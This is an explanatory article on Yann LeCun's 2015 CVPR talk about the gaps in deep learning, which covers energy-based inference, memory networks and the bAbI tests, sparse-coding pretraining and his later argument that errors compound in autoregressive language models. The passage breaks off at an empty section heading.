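# Yann LeCun's 2015 keynote "What's Wrong with Deep Learning?" and his later case against language models

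## Deep learning in June 2015 and the occasion of the talk

The computer scientist Yann LeCun gave a plenary talk titled "What's Wrong with Deep Learning?" on 10 June 2015 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR) in Boston. Deep learning means training networks with many layers to learn their own internal features instead of using features that engineers design by hand. LeCun had helped to invent the method and by 2015 was director of AI research at Facebook. In the talk's official abstract, he wrote that deep learning systems lacked reasoning, short-term memory and unsupervised learning. Over the following decade, these complaints grew into his argument that large language models, networks trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, are a dead end.

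### How deep learning came to dominate vision

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A popular function in 2015 was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(x, 0), so positive sums stay unchanged and negative ones become zero. In supervised learning, engineers give the network examples that people have labelled with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "car", and measure its error with a loss function. Back-propagation then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Unsupervised learning uses no labels, so the system has to find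 structure in the data alone.

A convolutional network is a neural network suited to images. It applies the same small filters at every position, so a filter that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere, and it pools neighbouring responses so that small shifts matter less. LeCun developed the design at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*. In *Deep Learning*, a slide deck from 2016 or later, he traced its inspiration to Hubel and Wiesel's work on the visual cortex and to Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron. He wrote that the object recognition networks of the time had 8 to 20 layers and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

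Most earlier vision systems learned only their last stage. An engineer wrote a program to extract features such as lines and corners, and a trainable classifier worked from those. MIT Technology Review's *Teaching Machines to Understand Us* (August 2015) described writing such programs as laborious work for human experts. Convolutional networks could learn every stage, but they needed many labelled examples and a lot of computation. ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the objects in them, supplied 1.2 million labelled training images, and fast graphics processors supplied the computing power. In 2012 Ilya Sutskever, who had trained at the University of Toronto, used deep learning to win an image recognition challenge, according to Innovators Under 35's *Ilya Sutskever* (2015). *cvpaper.challenge in 2016* (2017), a survey of more than 1,600 vision papers, calls the deep convolutional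 network of 2012 the most influential algorithm of its decade.

By the summer of 2015, deep learning had largely won the argument within computer vision. CVPR (2015) received a record 2,123 valid submissions and published 602 papers. Szeliski (2015), in *Microsoft's Rick Szeliski previews CVPR 2015*, counted deep learning among the field's most exciting and active areas. One attendee's impression, reported in *Reflections on CVPR 2015* (Feigin, 2015), was that at least 75% of the papers used neural networks or were about them. The *Official Program for CVPR 2015* fits that impression, since it opened with a session on convolutional architectures. One paper in that session already criticized deep networks by showing that they give confident answers about unrecognizable images.

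### The critic and the plan of the talk

LeCun had 55 minutes on the Wednesday morning, immediately before a plenary by the neuroscientist Jack Gallant on reverse engineering the human visual system. LeCun was himself a deep learning researcher. He completed a doctorate in Paris in 1987, did postdoctoral work in Toronto, joined Bell Labs in 1988, moved to New York University in 2003 and took charge of Facebook's new AI laboratory in late 2013. The day after the talk, he and three colleagues ran the conference's workshop on deep learning in vision. LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton later shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep networks, and published their joint lecture as *Deep Learning for AI*.

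The talk's 157 slides fall into two parts. In the first, LeCun recalled older ideas and defended end-to-end training, in which one loss function at the output adjusts every stage of a system from the raw pixels onward. In the second, he listed what was missing. The abstract had already named three things that the machines could not do, which were reasoning, memory and unsupervised learning, and in the slides he added the researchers' lack of theory.

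### Structured prediction and the check reader

Structured prediction, one of the older ideas, bears directly on reasoning. An ordinary classifier produces a single label, while structured prediction produces an output with many parts, such as a word or a body pose, where a decision about one part restricts the others. The amount on a handwritten check is one such output. Digits touch or break into pieces, so a machine cannot identify the characters without first finding where each one begins and ends, and it cannot reliably find those boundaries without identifying the characters.

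The reader that LeCun and colleagues built at Bell Labs handled both problems together. It cut the ink into small pieces and tried many ways of grouping them into characters. A convolutional network scored each candidate character, and a search procedure looked for the sequence with the best total score that formed a valid amount. The total works as an energy function, which assigns low values to compatible combinations of variables and high values to incompatible ones. During training, the engineers adjusted the network so that the correct amount as a whole had lower energy than incorrect ones. The network therefore learned from the whole system's mistakes, not just from isolated characters.

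Banks began using the reader in 1996. It read 50% of checks correctly, rejected 49% and misread 1%, so about one in fifty of the checks it accepted was wrong. That was accurate enough for a system that could reject the hard cases. According to LeCun's biography for the conference, the technology was reading an estimated 10 to 20% of all US checks in the early 2000s.

LeCun presented the check reader as an early example of combining deep learning with inference. It is strong evidence that a network and a search procedure can learn together, but much weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because the rules for a valid amount are few and engineers could write them down in advance. LeCun made a similar distinction in the abstract, which mentions later systems of this type for body pose and for labelling image regions, but adds that more complex reasoning would need "new concepts".

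### The missing theory

The gap in theory was awkward because it concerned training itself. The loss can be pictured as a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight, where height stands for error. Gradient descent only goes downhill, so if the landscape is convex, shaped like a single bowl, it leads to the bottom. A multilayer network's landscape is not convex, so descent might end in a poor local minimum, a hollow from which every small step leads up although much lower ground exists elsewhere. Kawaguchi (2016) recalled in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that a 1992 result showed that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, and that such worries did much to shrink the field. Many researchers moved to methods with convex losses.

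Training large networks worked better in practice than theory suggested it should. Researchers who trained them repeatedly from different random starting points got nearly the same performance each time. Choromanska, Henaff, Michael Mathieu, the mathematician Gérard Ben Arous and LeCun tried to explain why in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014), which they presented at a statistics and AI conference in 2015.

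A toy case from LeCun's later slides shows what the landscape looks like. Take a network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no non-linearity, and ask it to map 1 to 1. Its loss is

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (1 - w_1 w_2)^2.$$

Every pair of weights whose product is 1 solves the problem, so the solutions lie on two separate curves, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Between them, at the origin, the slope is zero and the loss is 1. The origin is a saddle point rather than a minimum, because the loss falls if the weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. Descent has to move toward one curve or the other, and either gives a solution.

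For a full network with ReLUs, Choromanska and colleagues wrote the output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output:

$$Y = q \sum_{\text{paths } p} a_p\, x_p\, w_{p,1}\, w_{p,2} \cdots w_{p,H}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of layers of weights, $q$ is a scaling constant, and $w_{p,1}$ to $w_{p,H}$ are the weights along path $p$. The input at the start of the path is $x_p$, and $a_p$ is 1 if every ReLU along the path is active and 0 otherwise. So the output is a polynomial in the weights whose terms switch on and off.

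To get further, the group made strong simplifications. They treated the inputs on different paths as independent random numbers with a normal distribution, although in a real network a single input feeds many paths. Each path was active with the same probability, whatever the input. They assumed that many weights are redundant, that the distinct ones are spread evenly through the network, and that the sum of their squares is fixed, which places them on a sphere. With these assumptions the loss takes the form

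$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}} \sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1,\dots,i_H}\, w_{i_1} \cdots w_{i_H},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the number of distinct weights and each $X$ is one of the random inputs. Physicists know this expression as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions, and Ben Arous and others had already worked out how its minima and saddle points are distributed.

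According to the borrowed results, the lowest critical points of a large system, where the slope is zero, lie in a narrow band just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band shrinks exponentially as the system grows. Intuitively, a minimum has to curve upward in every direction, and when there are many directions, a critical point at high loss almost always has some way down. Choromanska and colleagues also proved that finding the global minimum gets harder as the network grows, but argued that this hardly matters because the global minimum often fits the training data too closely. In experiments, they trained small two-layer networks many times on handwritten digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Bad minima turned up in the smaller networks and became rarer as the networks grew.

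Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and in 2015 some of them presented the removal of these assumptions to the Conference on Learning Theory as an open problem. Kawaguchi pointed out that the simplifications had removed both the correct labels and the non-linearity from the final formula. A model without labels has the same landscape whether the labels are right or shuffled at random, so it cannot explain why some tasks are learnable and others are not. The central claim about training, that gradient descent reaches the favourable band, was also a conjecture.

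Kawaguchi gave a partial answer, proving that every local minimum is a global minimum in deep networks with no non-linearity and a squared-error loss. The proof extends to ReLU networks under weaker versions of two of the seven original assumptions. However, one of these still makes a path's activity independent of the input, and averaging over that activity reduces the network to a linear one. Kawaguchi also found that networks with more than one hidden layer can have saddle points so flat that the local curvature doesn't indicate a way down.

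Later mathematicians kept using the tools but mostly gave up the literal claim. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, extended the calculation beyond ReLUs but described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent work has stopped deriving explicit links and uses objects like spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent. The 2015 argument is best read as a reason to stop worrying about local minima, not as a theory of deep learning. It does not explain why a network that fits its training images also does well on new ones.

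LeCun did not see the gap as a reason to hold back. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, a later reply to the researcher's comparison of machine learning to alchemy, he said that understanding was good but argued that in the history of technology the working artifact has almost always come before the theory.

### What LeCun was writing elsewhere

About two weeks before the talk, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton published the review article "Deep learning" in Nature. The review is mostly an account of success, but it ends with hopes similar to those in the talk: that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term, and that major progress would come from combining learned representations with complex reasoning. It is more confident about theory than the list in the slides, and treats poor local minima as rarely a problem for large networks. The contemporary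 objection to the review was about credit. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* uses the review as an example in arguing that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, even if someone else makes it popular.

LeCun had been blunter in an interview with Lee Gomes for *IEEE Spectrum* early in 2015. In the passages that *Brains, real and metaphorical* reproduces, he says his least favourite description of deep learning is that it "works just like the brain", because such claims lead to hype, and AI had already been through several winters after people promised what they could not deliver. Elsewhere in the interview he said that artificial systems were "missing some very basic principles of biological learning". A baby learns without labels that the world has three dimensions and that a hidden object is still there.

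In the interview, LeCun also explained why so little had come of this conviction. He, Hinton and Bengio had started the revival of neural networks in the mid-2000s with unsupervised methods, and had some success using them to prepare deep networks for training. Then supervised convolutional networks, a design more than twenty years old, overtook the unsupervised methods. LeCun said that unsupervised techniques worked by 2015, but that anyone could beat them by collecting more data and going back to supervised learning. He said this was why every industrial application was supervised, though he expected that to change.

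## What the talk proposed for reasoning, memory and unsupervised learning

### Reasoning as a search for low energy

In a slide titled "Reasoning as Energy Minimization", LeCun generalized the method behind the check reader. The scheme has three groups of variables. X is what the system observes, such as an image, and Y is the answer it has to give. Z stands for latent variables, quantities that nobody observes, even during training, but that the system must work out in order to explain the input. In the check reader, Z would include the places where one character ends and the next begins. The energy E(X, Y, Z) is low when all three fit together. To judge an answer Y, the system looks for the Z that suits it best:

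$$F(X, Y) = \min_Z E(X, Y, Z).$$

It then returns the Y with the lowest F.

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) illustrates latent variables with a program that looks for one face in a large photograph. Y is "face" or "no face", and Z is the position of the face. A trained function scores each window of the photograph, giving a low score when a face fills the window. The answer "no face" has a fixed energy T. If three windows score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, and T is 0.5, the best position for "face" is the second window. F is then 0.2 for "face" and 0.5 for "no face", so the program reports a face in the second window. The program can learn from photographs whose labels don't give the position, because it fills in the position itself.

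An ordinary network puts every input through the same fixed sequence of calculations and outputs the result as its answer. A search can instead compare whole answers with the evidence and reject one whose parts each looked plausible. It can also spend longer on a hard input, or keep two readings of an ambiguous one until there is a reason to choose between them.

There may be far too many possible answers Y to try each one. Y could be any English sentence, or any consistent labelling of the pixels in an image. If each answer corresponds to a path through a graph, as in the check reader, dynamic programming can find the best one without listing them all. If Y is continuous and the energy is smooth, gradient descent can adjust Y while the weights stay fixed. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that in many other cases the search is approximate and can miss the answer with the lowest energy.

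They also explained why they preferred energies to probabilities. The usual conversion is

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{e^{-\beta F(X,Y)}}{\sum_{y} e^{-\beta F(X,y)}},$$

where β is a positive constant that controls how strongly the probabilities favour low energies. The denominator, which physicists call the partition function, adds up a term for every possible answer, and for sentences or images nobody can compute it exactly. A system that only has to choose an answer can do without it, since it needs to know which energy is lowest and nothing more.

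LeCun and colleagues called energy minimization "a convenient way to represent the general process of reasoning and inference". This is a modest claim. The scheme defines the right answer as the one with the lowest energy, but it doesn't provide a way to find that answer in a huge space, or an energy function for problems less well defined than reading a check. It is also general enough to cover a face detector that tries every window, which few people would call reasoning.

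### A separate memory

The usual tool for sequences such as sentences in 2015 was the recurrent network. It reads one item at a time and summarizes what it has read so far in a fixed-length list of numbers, called its state. LeCun claimed in the slides that recurrent networks forget quickly and need a separate memory module, comparable to the hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming new memories.

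LeCun, Bengio and Hinton explained the forgetting in a tutorial later that year. To protect a stored value from noise, a recurrent network has to shrink small disturbances at each step. Back-propagation then shrinks the training signal in the same way as it works backwards through the sequence. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 0.5% is left after 50 steps, and the network can hardly learn that a word 50 positions earlier mattered. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent design from 1997, contains a loop that keeps the factor just below 1. With a factor of 0.99, about 60% survives 50 steps. This helps with training, but the LSTM still has to compress a whole story into a fixed-size state.

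Memory networks, which Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes introduced in 2014, store the story itself. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) described the design and tested it on simple stories. One story has three sentences: John is in the playground, John picked up the football, and Bob went to the kitchen. The question, which LeCun also used in his slides, is "Where is the football?" No single sentence contains the answer, so the system has to combine the first two.

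A memory network does this with four components. The input component, I, converts each sentence into an internal form, in the simplest version a record of which words it contains. The generalization component, G, updates the memory, here just by writing each sentence into an empty slot. The output component, O, then looks up the relevant facts in two steps:

$$o_1 = \arg\max_i \, s(q, m_i), \qquad o_2 = \arg\max_i \, s([q, m_{o_1}], m_i).$$

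q is the question, m_i is the sentence in slot i, and s is a learned score for how well two pieces of text match. In the first step, the best match for the question is "John picked up the football". In the second, the network compares every sentence with the question and this first fact together, and "John is in the playground" scores highest because it concerns John. The response component, R, then scores every word in the vocabulary against the question and the two facts, and returns "playground". The network also receives information about which sentences are older, since John might have moved several times.

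The design directly addressed LeCun's complaint about memory. It also included a small amount of reasoning, but the lookup was greedy, meaning that once the network had selected its first fact, it never changed that selection.

### The question-answering test

Weston and colleagues built a set of tests called bAbI to find out what such systems could do. A simulation resembling a text adventure game moved characters and objects around and produced the stories, questions and correct answers. There were 20 tasks, each meant to test one skill, with 1,000 questions for training and 1,000 for testing. The vocabulary had about 150 words, and a typical task involved four characters, six places and three objects. Anyone who could read the language could answer every question correctly. A system passed a task if it answered at least 95% of the test questions correctly.

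The simplest baseline was an n-gram classifier, which predicted the answer from short word sequences in sentences that shared a word with the question. The group also tried an LSTM and a structured SVM, a more traditional language-processing system that used hand-built features and tools other researchers had trained on large labelled collections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on selected tasks and the average over all 20.

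| Task | N-gram | LSTM | Structured SVM | Original memory network | Extended memory network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two supporting facts | 2 | 20 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Three supporting facts | 7 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 100 |
| Basic deduction | 20 | 21 | 96 | 74 | 100 |
| Positional reasoning | 46 | 51 | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Path finding | 0 | 8 | 49 | 0 | 36 |
| Average of 20 tasks | 34 | 49 | 79 | 75 | 93 |

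The LSTM passed none of the tasks, the original memory network passed seven, and the extended one passed 16. Most of the improvement came from fixing specific weaknesses. The original network always looked up two facts, so it failed when a question needed three. The extended one kept looking up facts until it predicted a stop signal. The original also ignored word order, so it couldn't distinguish "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?", which contain the same words. The extended network fixed this by recording two- and three-word sequences. Adding a non-linear matching function raised the score on yes/no questions from about chance to 100%.

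The comparison with the LSTM was an unfair test of memory because the memory networks were given the sentences that supported each answer during training, while the LSTM was trained only on the questions and answers. Weston and colleagues pointed this out and described the extra supervision as far stronger than is typically realistic. They also reported that newer memory networks, including one by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in 2015, could learn without it.

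In the slides, LeCun expected path finding and deduction to be hard because they need search. He was right about path finding. A typical question gives the positions of several rooms and asks how to get from the den to the kitchen. If the den is east of the hallway and the kitchen is north of the hallway, the answer is west, then north. The extended memory network got 36% of these right, and it still failed the task with 10,000 training examples. The structured SVM got 49%, perhaps because it compared whole combinations of up to three facts instead of choosing facts one at a time. Weston and colleagues concluded that path finding and positional reasoning needed a general search algorithm inside the inference procedure, which none of their systems had.

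The extended network needed only 100 examples to pass a simple deduction test. Given that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, it had to name what Gertrude feared. But every question follows the same single-step pattern, so two lookups are enough and no search is needed. The group planned harder versions and expected those to need search as well. These results suggest that a separate memory works well for remembering and chaining facts but does little to solve the harder problem of search.

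### Learning without labels

LeCun also described unsupervised learning in terms of energy functions. Without labels, the model has only the data, Y, and training should make the energy low for real examples and high for everything else. A good energy function for photographs would be low for any natural scene and high for random pixels.

K-means, an old method for sorting data into clusters, provides a small example. It represents each cluster by one typical point, or prototype, and the energy of any point is its squared distance to the nearest prototype. With prototypes at 0 and 10,

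$$E(Y) = \min\big(Y^2,\ (Y-10)^2\big),$$

so the point 9 has an energy of 1 and the point 5 an energy of 25. The choice of prototype is a latent variable, which the system finds by minimization. Learning moves the prototypes toward the data. If the second one moves from 10 to 9, the energy at 9 falls from 1 to 0 while the energy at 11 rises from 1 to 4. With just two prototypes, the energy can't be low everywhere.

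More flexible models have no such guarantee. LeCun and colleagues showed this with 200 pairs of numbers in which Y was the square of X. One small network processed X, another processed Y, and the energy was the difference between their outputs. When training only lowered the energy of the correct pairs, the two networks learned to give the same output whatever their inputs, so every pair had zero energy, right or wrong. This failure is called collapse. The group prevented it by also raising the energy of whichever wrong answer had the lowest energy. LeCun's later designs, which also compare the outputs of two networks, had to avoid collapse too.

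Raising the energy of everything else is harder because there are "too many bad answers," as LeCun (2006) wrote in *Energy-Based Models*, a set of tutorial slides. A 10-by-10 image of black or white pixels, for example, can take about 10³⁰ forms, nearly all of them meaningless.

The 2015 slides list seven strategies for dealing with it, of three kinds. The first kind limits how much of the space can have low energy. K-means and principal component analysis do this by construction. Principal component analysis fits a flat surface to the data and uses the squared distance from that surface as the energy. Sparse coding gets a similar effect by adding a penalty.

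Other strategies push the energy down at the data and up elsewhere. Maximum likelihood, the standard method in statistics, pushes it up everywhere, which requires the partition function, a quantity that is often hard to compute. Contrastive divergence pushes the energy up only at selected points, usually ones near the data where the model wrongly assigns low energy. This takes much less computation, but regions it never samples can keep a low energy.

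The remaining three strategies shape the energy only near the data. Score matching makes the energy's slope small and its curvature large at each example, so that the example sits at a local minimum. The other two use auto-encoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, and take the reconstruction error as the energy. A denoising auto-encoder learns to restore corrupted examples, and so learns the direction back to the data. A contractive auto-encoder keeps its output as constant as possible when the input changes, so the error grows as the input moves away from a real example.

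### Predictive sparse decomposition

The method from LeCun's own group was predictive sparse decomposition, or PSD, a form of sparse coding. Kavukcuoglu, Ranzato and LeCun (2008), in *Fast Inference in Sparse Coding Algorithms with Applications to Object Recognition*, trained it on small patches of photographs by minimizing

$$\|Y - BZ\|^2 + \lambda \|Z\|_1 + \alpha \|Z - F(Y)\|^2.$$

Y is the patch, written as a list of pixel values. The columns of B are basic patterns, which after training look mostly like short edges in different directions. The latent variable Z, called the code, specifies how much of each pattern to use. (F here is a small network, not the minimized energy of the previous slide.)

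The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small if the weighted patterns add up to the patch. There are more patterns than pixels, so this term alone could be zero for almost any patch, including random noise. The second term adds up the sizes of all the numbers in the code, which favours codes made mostly of zeros, so only patches that a few patterns can build have low energy. The third term measures how far the code is from the prediction of the network F, which multiplies the patch's pixels by a set of filters and applies a simple non-linear function.

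Training alternates between two steps for each patch. The algorithm first holds the patterns and the predictor constant and searches for the best code, starting from the prediction. It then uses this code to improve the patterns and the predictor slightly. It also rescales the patterns to a standard length, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty just by making the patterns larger and the codes smaller.

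After training, the engineers can drop the search and use the predictor alone. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found it more than 100 times faster than the exact sparse coding algorithm they compared it with, and object recognition using its codes was at least as accurate. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes PSD as an approximation to sparse coding with a fast encoder. In a sense, this runs against LeCun's proposal for reasoning, which was to add search to networks that answered in a single pass. PSD uses search during training to produce a network that no longer needs it. Dropping the search makes sense for perception, where speed matters and the same kinds of patch recur.

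The group built deep networks one layer at a time. They trained the first layer on images, rectified and normalized its outputs, averaged neighbouring responses, and trained the second layer on the results. Then they added a classifier on top and trained the whole network with labels. Kavukcuoglu, Sermanet and colleagues adapted the method to convolutional networks in *Learning Convolutional Feature Hierarchies for Visual Recognition* (2010). Training on isolated patches had produced many shifted copies of the same pattern, and training on larger windows reduced this redundancy.

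### Pedestrians, and the objection from labelled data

The slides use pedestrian detection as the practical example. In *Pedestrian Detection with Unsupervised Multi-Stage Feature Learning*, Sermanet, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2012) trained convolutional networks with and without PSD pretraining on INRIA, a fairly small collection of street and outdoor photographs. When the detection threshold allowed one false alarm per image, the network missed 23.39% of pedestrians with supervised training alone and 17.1% with pretraining.

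A change to the architecture helped about as much. When the classifier received the outputs of the first layer as well as the second, so that it could use fine details along with overall shape, the miss rate was 17.29% without pretraining. Adding pretraining cut that by more than a third, to 10.55%, which suggests that pretraining contributed something the architecture did not.

On the INRIA test images, measured over a range of thresholds, at least one competing detector with hand-designed features did slightly better than the network, and on the harder Caltech collection the network performed poorly except on large pedestrians. More importantly, the unsupervised stage used the same small set of images as the supervised stage, so the experiment showed that pretraining could get more out of scarce data. It did not test the larger hope that a system could learn how the visual world works from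 huge amounts of unlabelled images or video.

There was already evidence that the benefit of unsupervised pretraining might not last. *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2016), which LeCun co-wrote in 2011 but did not publish at the time, noted recent results suggesting that such pretraining added little to purely supervised training once the network had suitable non-linear functions. The pedestrian-detection result shows that this was not true of every task, but the tasks where pretraining clearly helped tended to have few labels.

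It was also unclear what a system without labels should try to learn. LeCun asked in his abstract "what principles should unsupervised learning be based on?" but left the question open. In a PSD experiment on handwritten digits, the method reconstructed the images less accurately than three competing methods, but its codes gave the best recognition, so better reconstruction evidently didn't mean a more useful representation. The seven strategies for keeping the energy high away from the data don't settle what to learn either, because a model can do that while using most of its capacity on details that nobody needs.

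He had little doubt that computer vision would need breakthroughs in unsupervised learning, especially for understanding video. But he had conceded in the *IEEE Spectrum* interview that adding labelled data still worked better than the unsupervised methods of the time.

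## From missing abilities to a case against language models, 2016 to 2024

Two of the gaps on LeCun's list, memory and unsupervised learning, began to close within about three years of the talk. Both advances came mainly from work on text, while LeCun was concentrating on images and video.

### From memory networks to the transformer

The first memory networks had to learn from marked supporting sentences because their lookup step picked the single best match. A small change in a weight usually leaves such a choice as it was and occasionally flips it, so back-propagation has no slope to follow. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, replaced the choice with a weighted average. Their network turns the question into a list of numbers, u, and each stored sentence i into two lists, m_i for matching and c_i for content. It then computes

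$$p_i = \frac{e^{u \cdot m_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot m_j}}, \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, c_i.$$

The product u·m_i is a matching score, and the first formula, called a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In the football story, suppose "John picked up the football" scores 2, "John is in the playground" 1 and "Bob went to the kitchen" 0. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The result o consists mostly of the first sentence, with a little of the others, and it changes smoothly when the network's weights change. The network can therefore learn by back-propagation which sentences matter, using only questions and answers.

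The network then adds o to u and reads its memory again, repeating this for a number of rounds, or hops, set by its designers. On questions that needed two facts, a version with one hop got 62% wrong, and a version with two hops got 15.6% wrong. Over all 20 bAbI tasks, with 1,000 training questions each, the best version averaged 12.6% errors, against 6.7% for the memory network that had learned from marked sentences. The marks still helped, but the system could now learn without them. It could also learn to predict the next word of ordinary text, where nobody could have marked the supporting facts, and did about as well as recurrent networks.

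Researchers in Bengio's laboratory had used a similar weighted lookup, called attention, to let a translation network look back at the words of the original sentence. Their network was still recurrent. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and built a network, the transformer, around attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

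Each word has a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of Q, K and V. They correspond to u, m and c in the memory network. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a query, keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax becomes almost all-or-nothing again. The main difference from a memory network is that the model does separate lookups for every word, eight at a time in the original design, and repeats them in each layer. Vaswani and colleagues cited end-to-end memory networks as earlier work.

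The transformer largely removed the cause of forgetting that LeCun had described, because attention connects two words 50 positions apart in one step instead of 50. A transformer can also process all the words of a text at once during training, which suits graphics processors. But attention compares every word with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

In 2015 LeCun wanted to attach a separate memory to a recurrent network. The transformer kept the lookup and dropped the recurrent network. It looks up information in the text it is currently processing, so it doesn't keep a lasting record of new experiences. In his June 2018 slides, *The Power and Limits Of Deep Learning*, LeCun still called for a "hippocampus" and did not list the transformer among the candidates. He later described transformers as stacks of associative memory modules in an interview,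 *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026).

### The cake, and why text came first

In February 2016 LeCun gave his inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, *L'apprentissage Profond*. He listed "four missing pieces for AI": theory, combining deep learning with reasoning and memory, combining the different types of learning, and effective unsupervised learning. These were close to the gaps he had named the previous summer. His course that spring had separate lectures on "Reasoning, attention, memory" and "Unsupervised learning", according to Collège de France's *Unsupervised learning* (2016).

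In the inaugural lecture, LeCun also compared the types of learning to parts of a cake. Reinforcement learning was the cherry, in which a machine learns from occasional rewards that give it a few bits of information for some of its attempts. Supervised learning was the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Unsupervised learning, in which a machine predicts any part of its input from the rest, was the cake itself, with millions of bits per example. Because of this difference, LeCun thought only unsupervised learning could train networks with billions of weights. But his figure for unsupervised learning counts every bit of the input, including detail that no machine could predict.

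Unpredictable detail held back LeCun's work on video. If a ball is equally likely to roll one metre to the left or to the right, a network that minimizes squared error does best by predicting the midpoint, where the ball will never be. In an image, the same averaging produces a blur. His group had some success with adversarial training, in which one network generates predictions while another learns to tell them from real images, but he said it was far from a complete solution.

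According to notes by Vodrahalli (2017), *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, LeCun spoke of "predictive learning" in a November 2017 lecture and defined common sense as the ability to fill in the blanks. He also said that an intelligent agent needs a model of the world so that it can try out actions before taking them. By June 2018 he was calling the bottom layer of the cake "self-supervised" learning, meaning learning without human labels by predicting hidden parts of the data from visible ones. The new name was more exact because the system does receive right answers, which come from the data. A note in LeCun's slides adds that self-supervised learning is what many people mean by unsupervised learning.

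The method then succeeded on a large scale with text. Google's BERT (2018) learned to restore words that its designers had hidden in sentences. OpenAI's GPT series learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. Text is easier than video because the possible answers form a finite list. A model of the GPT kind splits the probability of a whole text into factors:

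$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

The 37,000 tokens that Vaswani and colleagues used for English and German can form about 5 × 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. LeCun's old objection to probabilities was that summing over so many possibilities is infeasible. But each factor, the probability of one token given those before it, needs a sum over only 37,000 terms. The same method can't be applied directly to video because nobody has a comparable list of all possible frames.

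LeCun classes BERT as a denoising auto-encoder, one of the seven strategies in his 2015 slides. He was right about the principle of self-supervised learning, but he said in the interview with Manyika that he had not expected it to succeed mainly in language. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

### Errors that compound

By 2024 LeCun was calling language models useful and an impressive demonstration of self-supervised learning, but not a path to human-level intelligence. In a March interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he said they could understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. Reasoning and memory had been on his list of missing abilities since 2015. His new argument was that the design of language models prevented them from fully acquiring these abilities.

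One argument concerns autoregressive generation, which means producing an output one piece at a time, each conditioned on the pieces already produced. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), slides for a lecture at Harvard, e is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^n.$$

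With e = 0.01, this probability is about 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.00004 at 1,000. Reducing e to 0.001 only slows the decline, so the probability halves about every 700 tokens instead of every 70. LeCun argues in posts reproduced on the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He calls it "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in the Harvard slides.

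The formula is correct for the process it describes. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* was an early informal reply. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) explains that the formula assumes the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The last assumption matters most. Suppose a model has a 0.01 probability of going wrong at each token, but once it has gone wrong, it has a 0.1 probability of correcting the mistake at each token. The probability of being on track then settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91, however long the answer gets.

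A checker that tests each step, such as proof-verification software, can also change the result. If a perfect checker allows a second, independent attempt whenever a step fails, the failure rate per step falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 0.00004 to about 0.90. Many tasks have no such checker, and a model that doesn't notice a mistake may build on it. How often models recover from mistakes can't be calculated from the formula and has to be measured.

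LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". Fridman suggested that training on mostly true text might pull answers back toward the truth. LeCun replied that developers could train a model to answer perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining questions were too varied to cover and unusual prompts could still produce nonsense. This may be true, but it is a different argument. An unfamiliar question can make a model go wrong in its first few words, so the argument doesn't explain why long answers in particular should fail.

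### A fixed amount of computation

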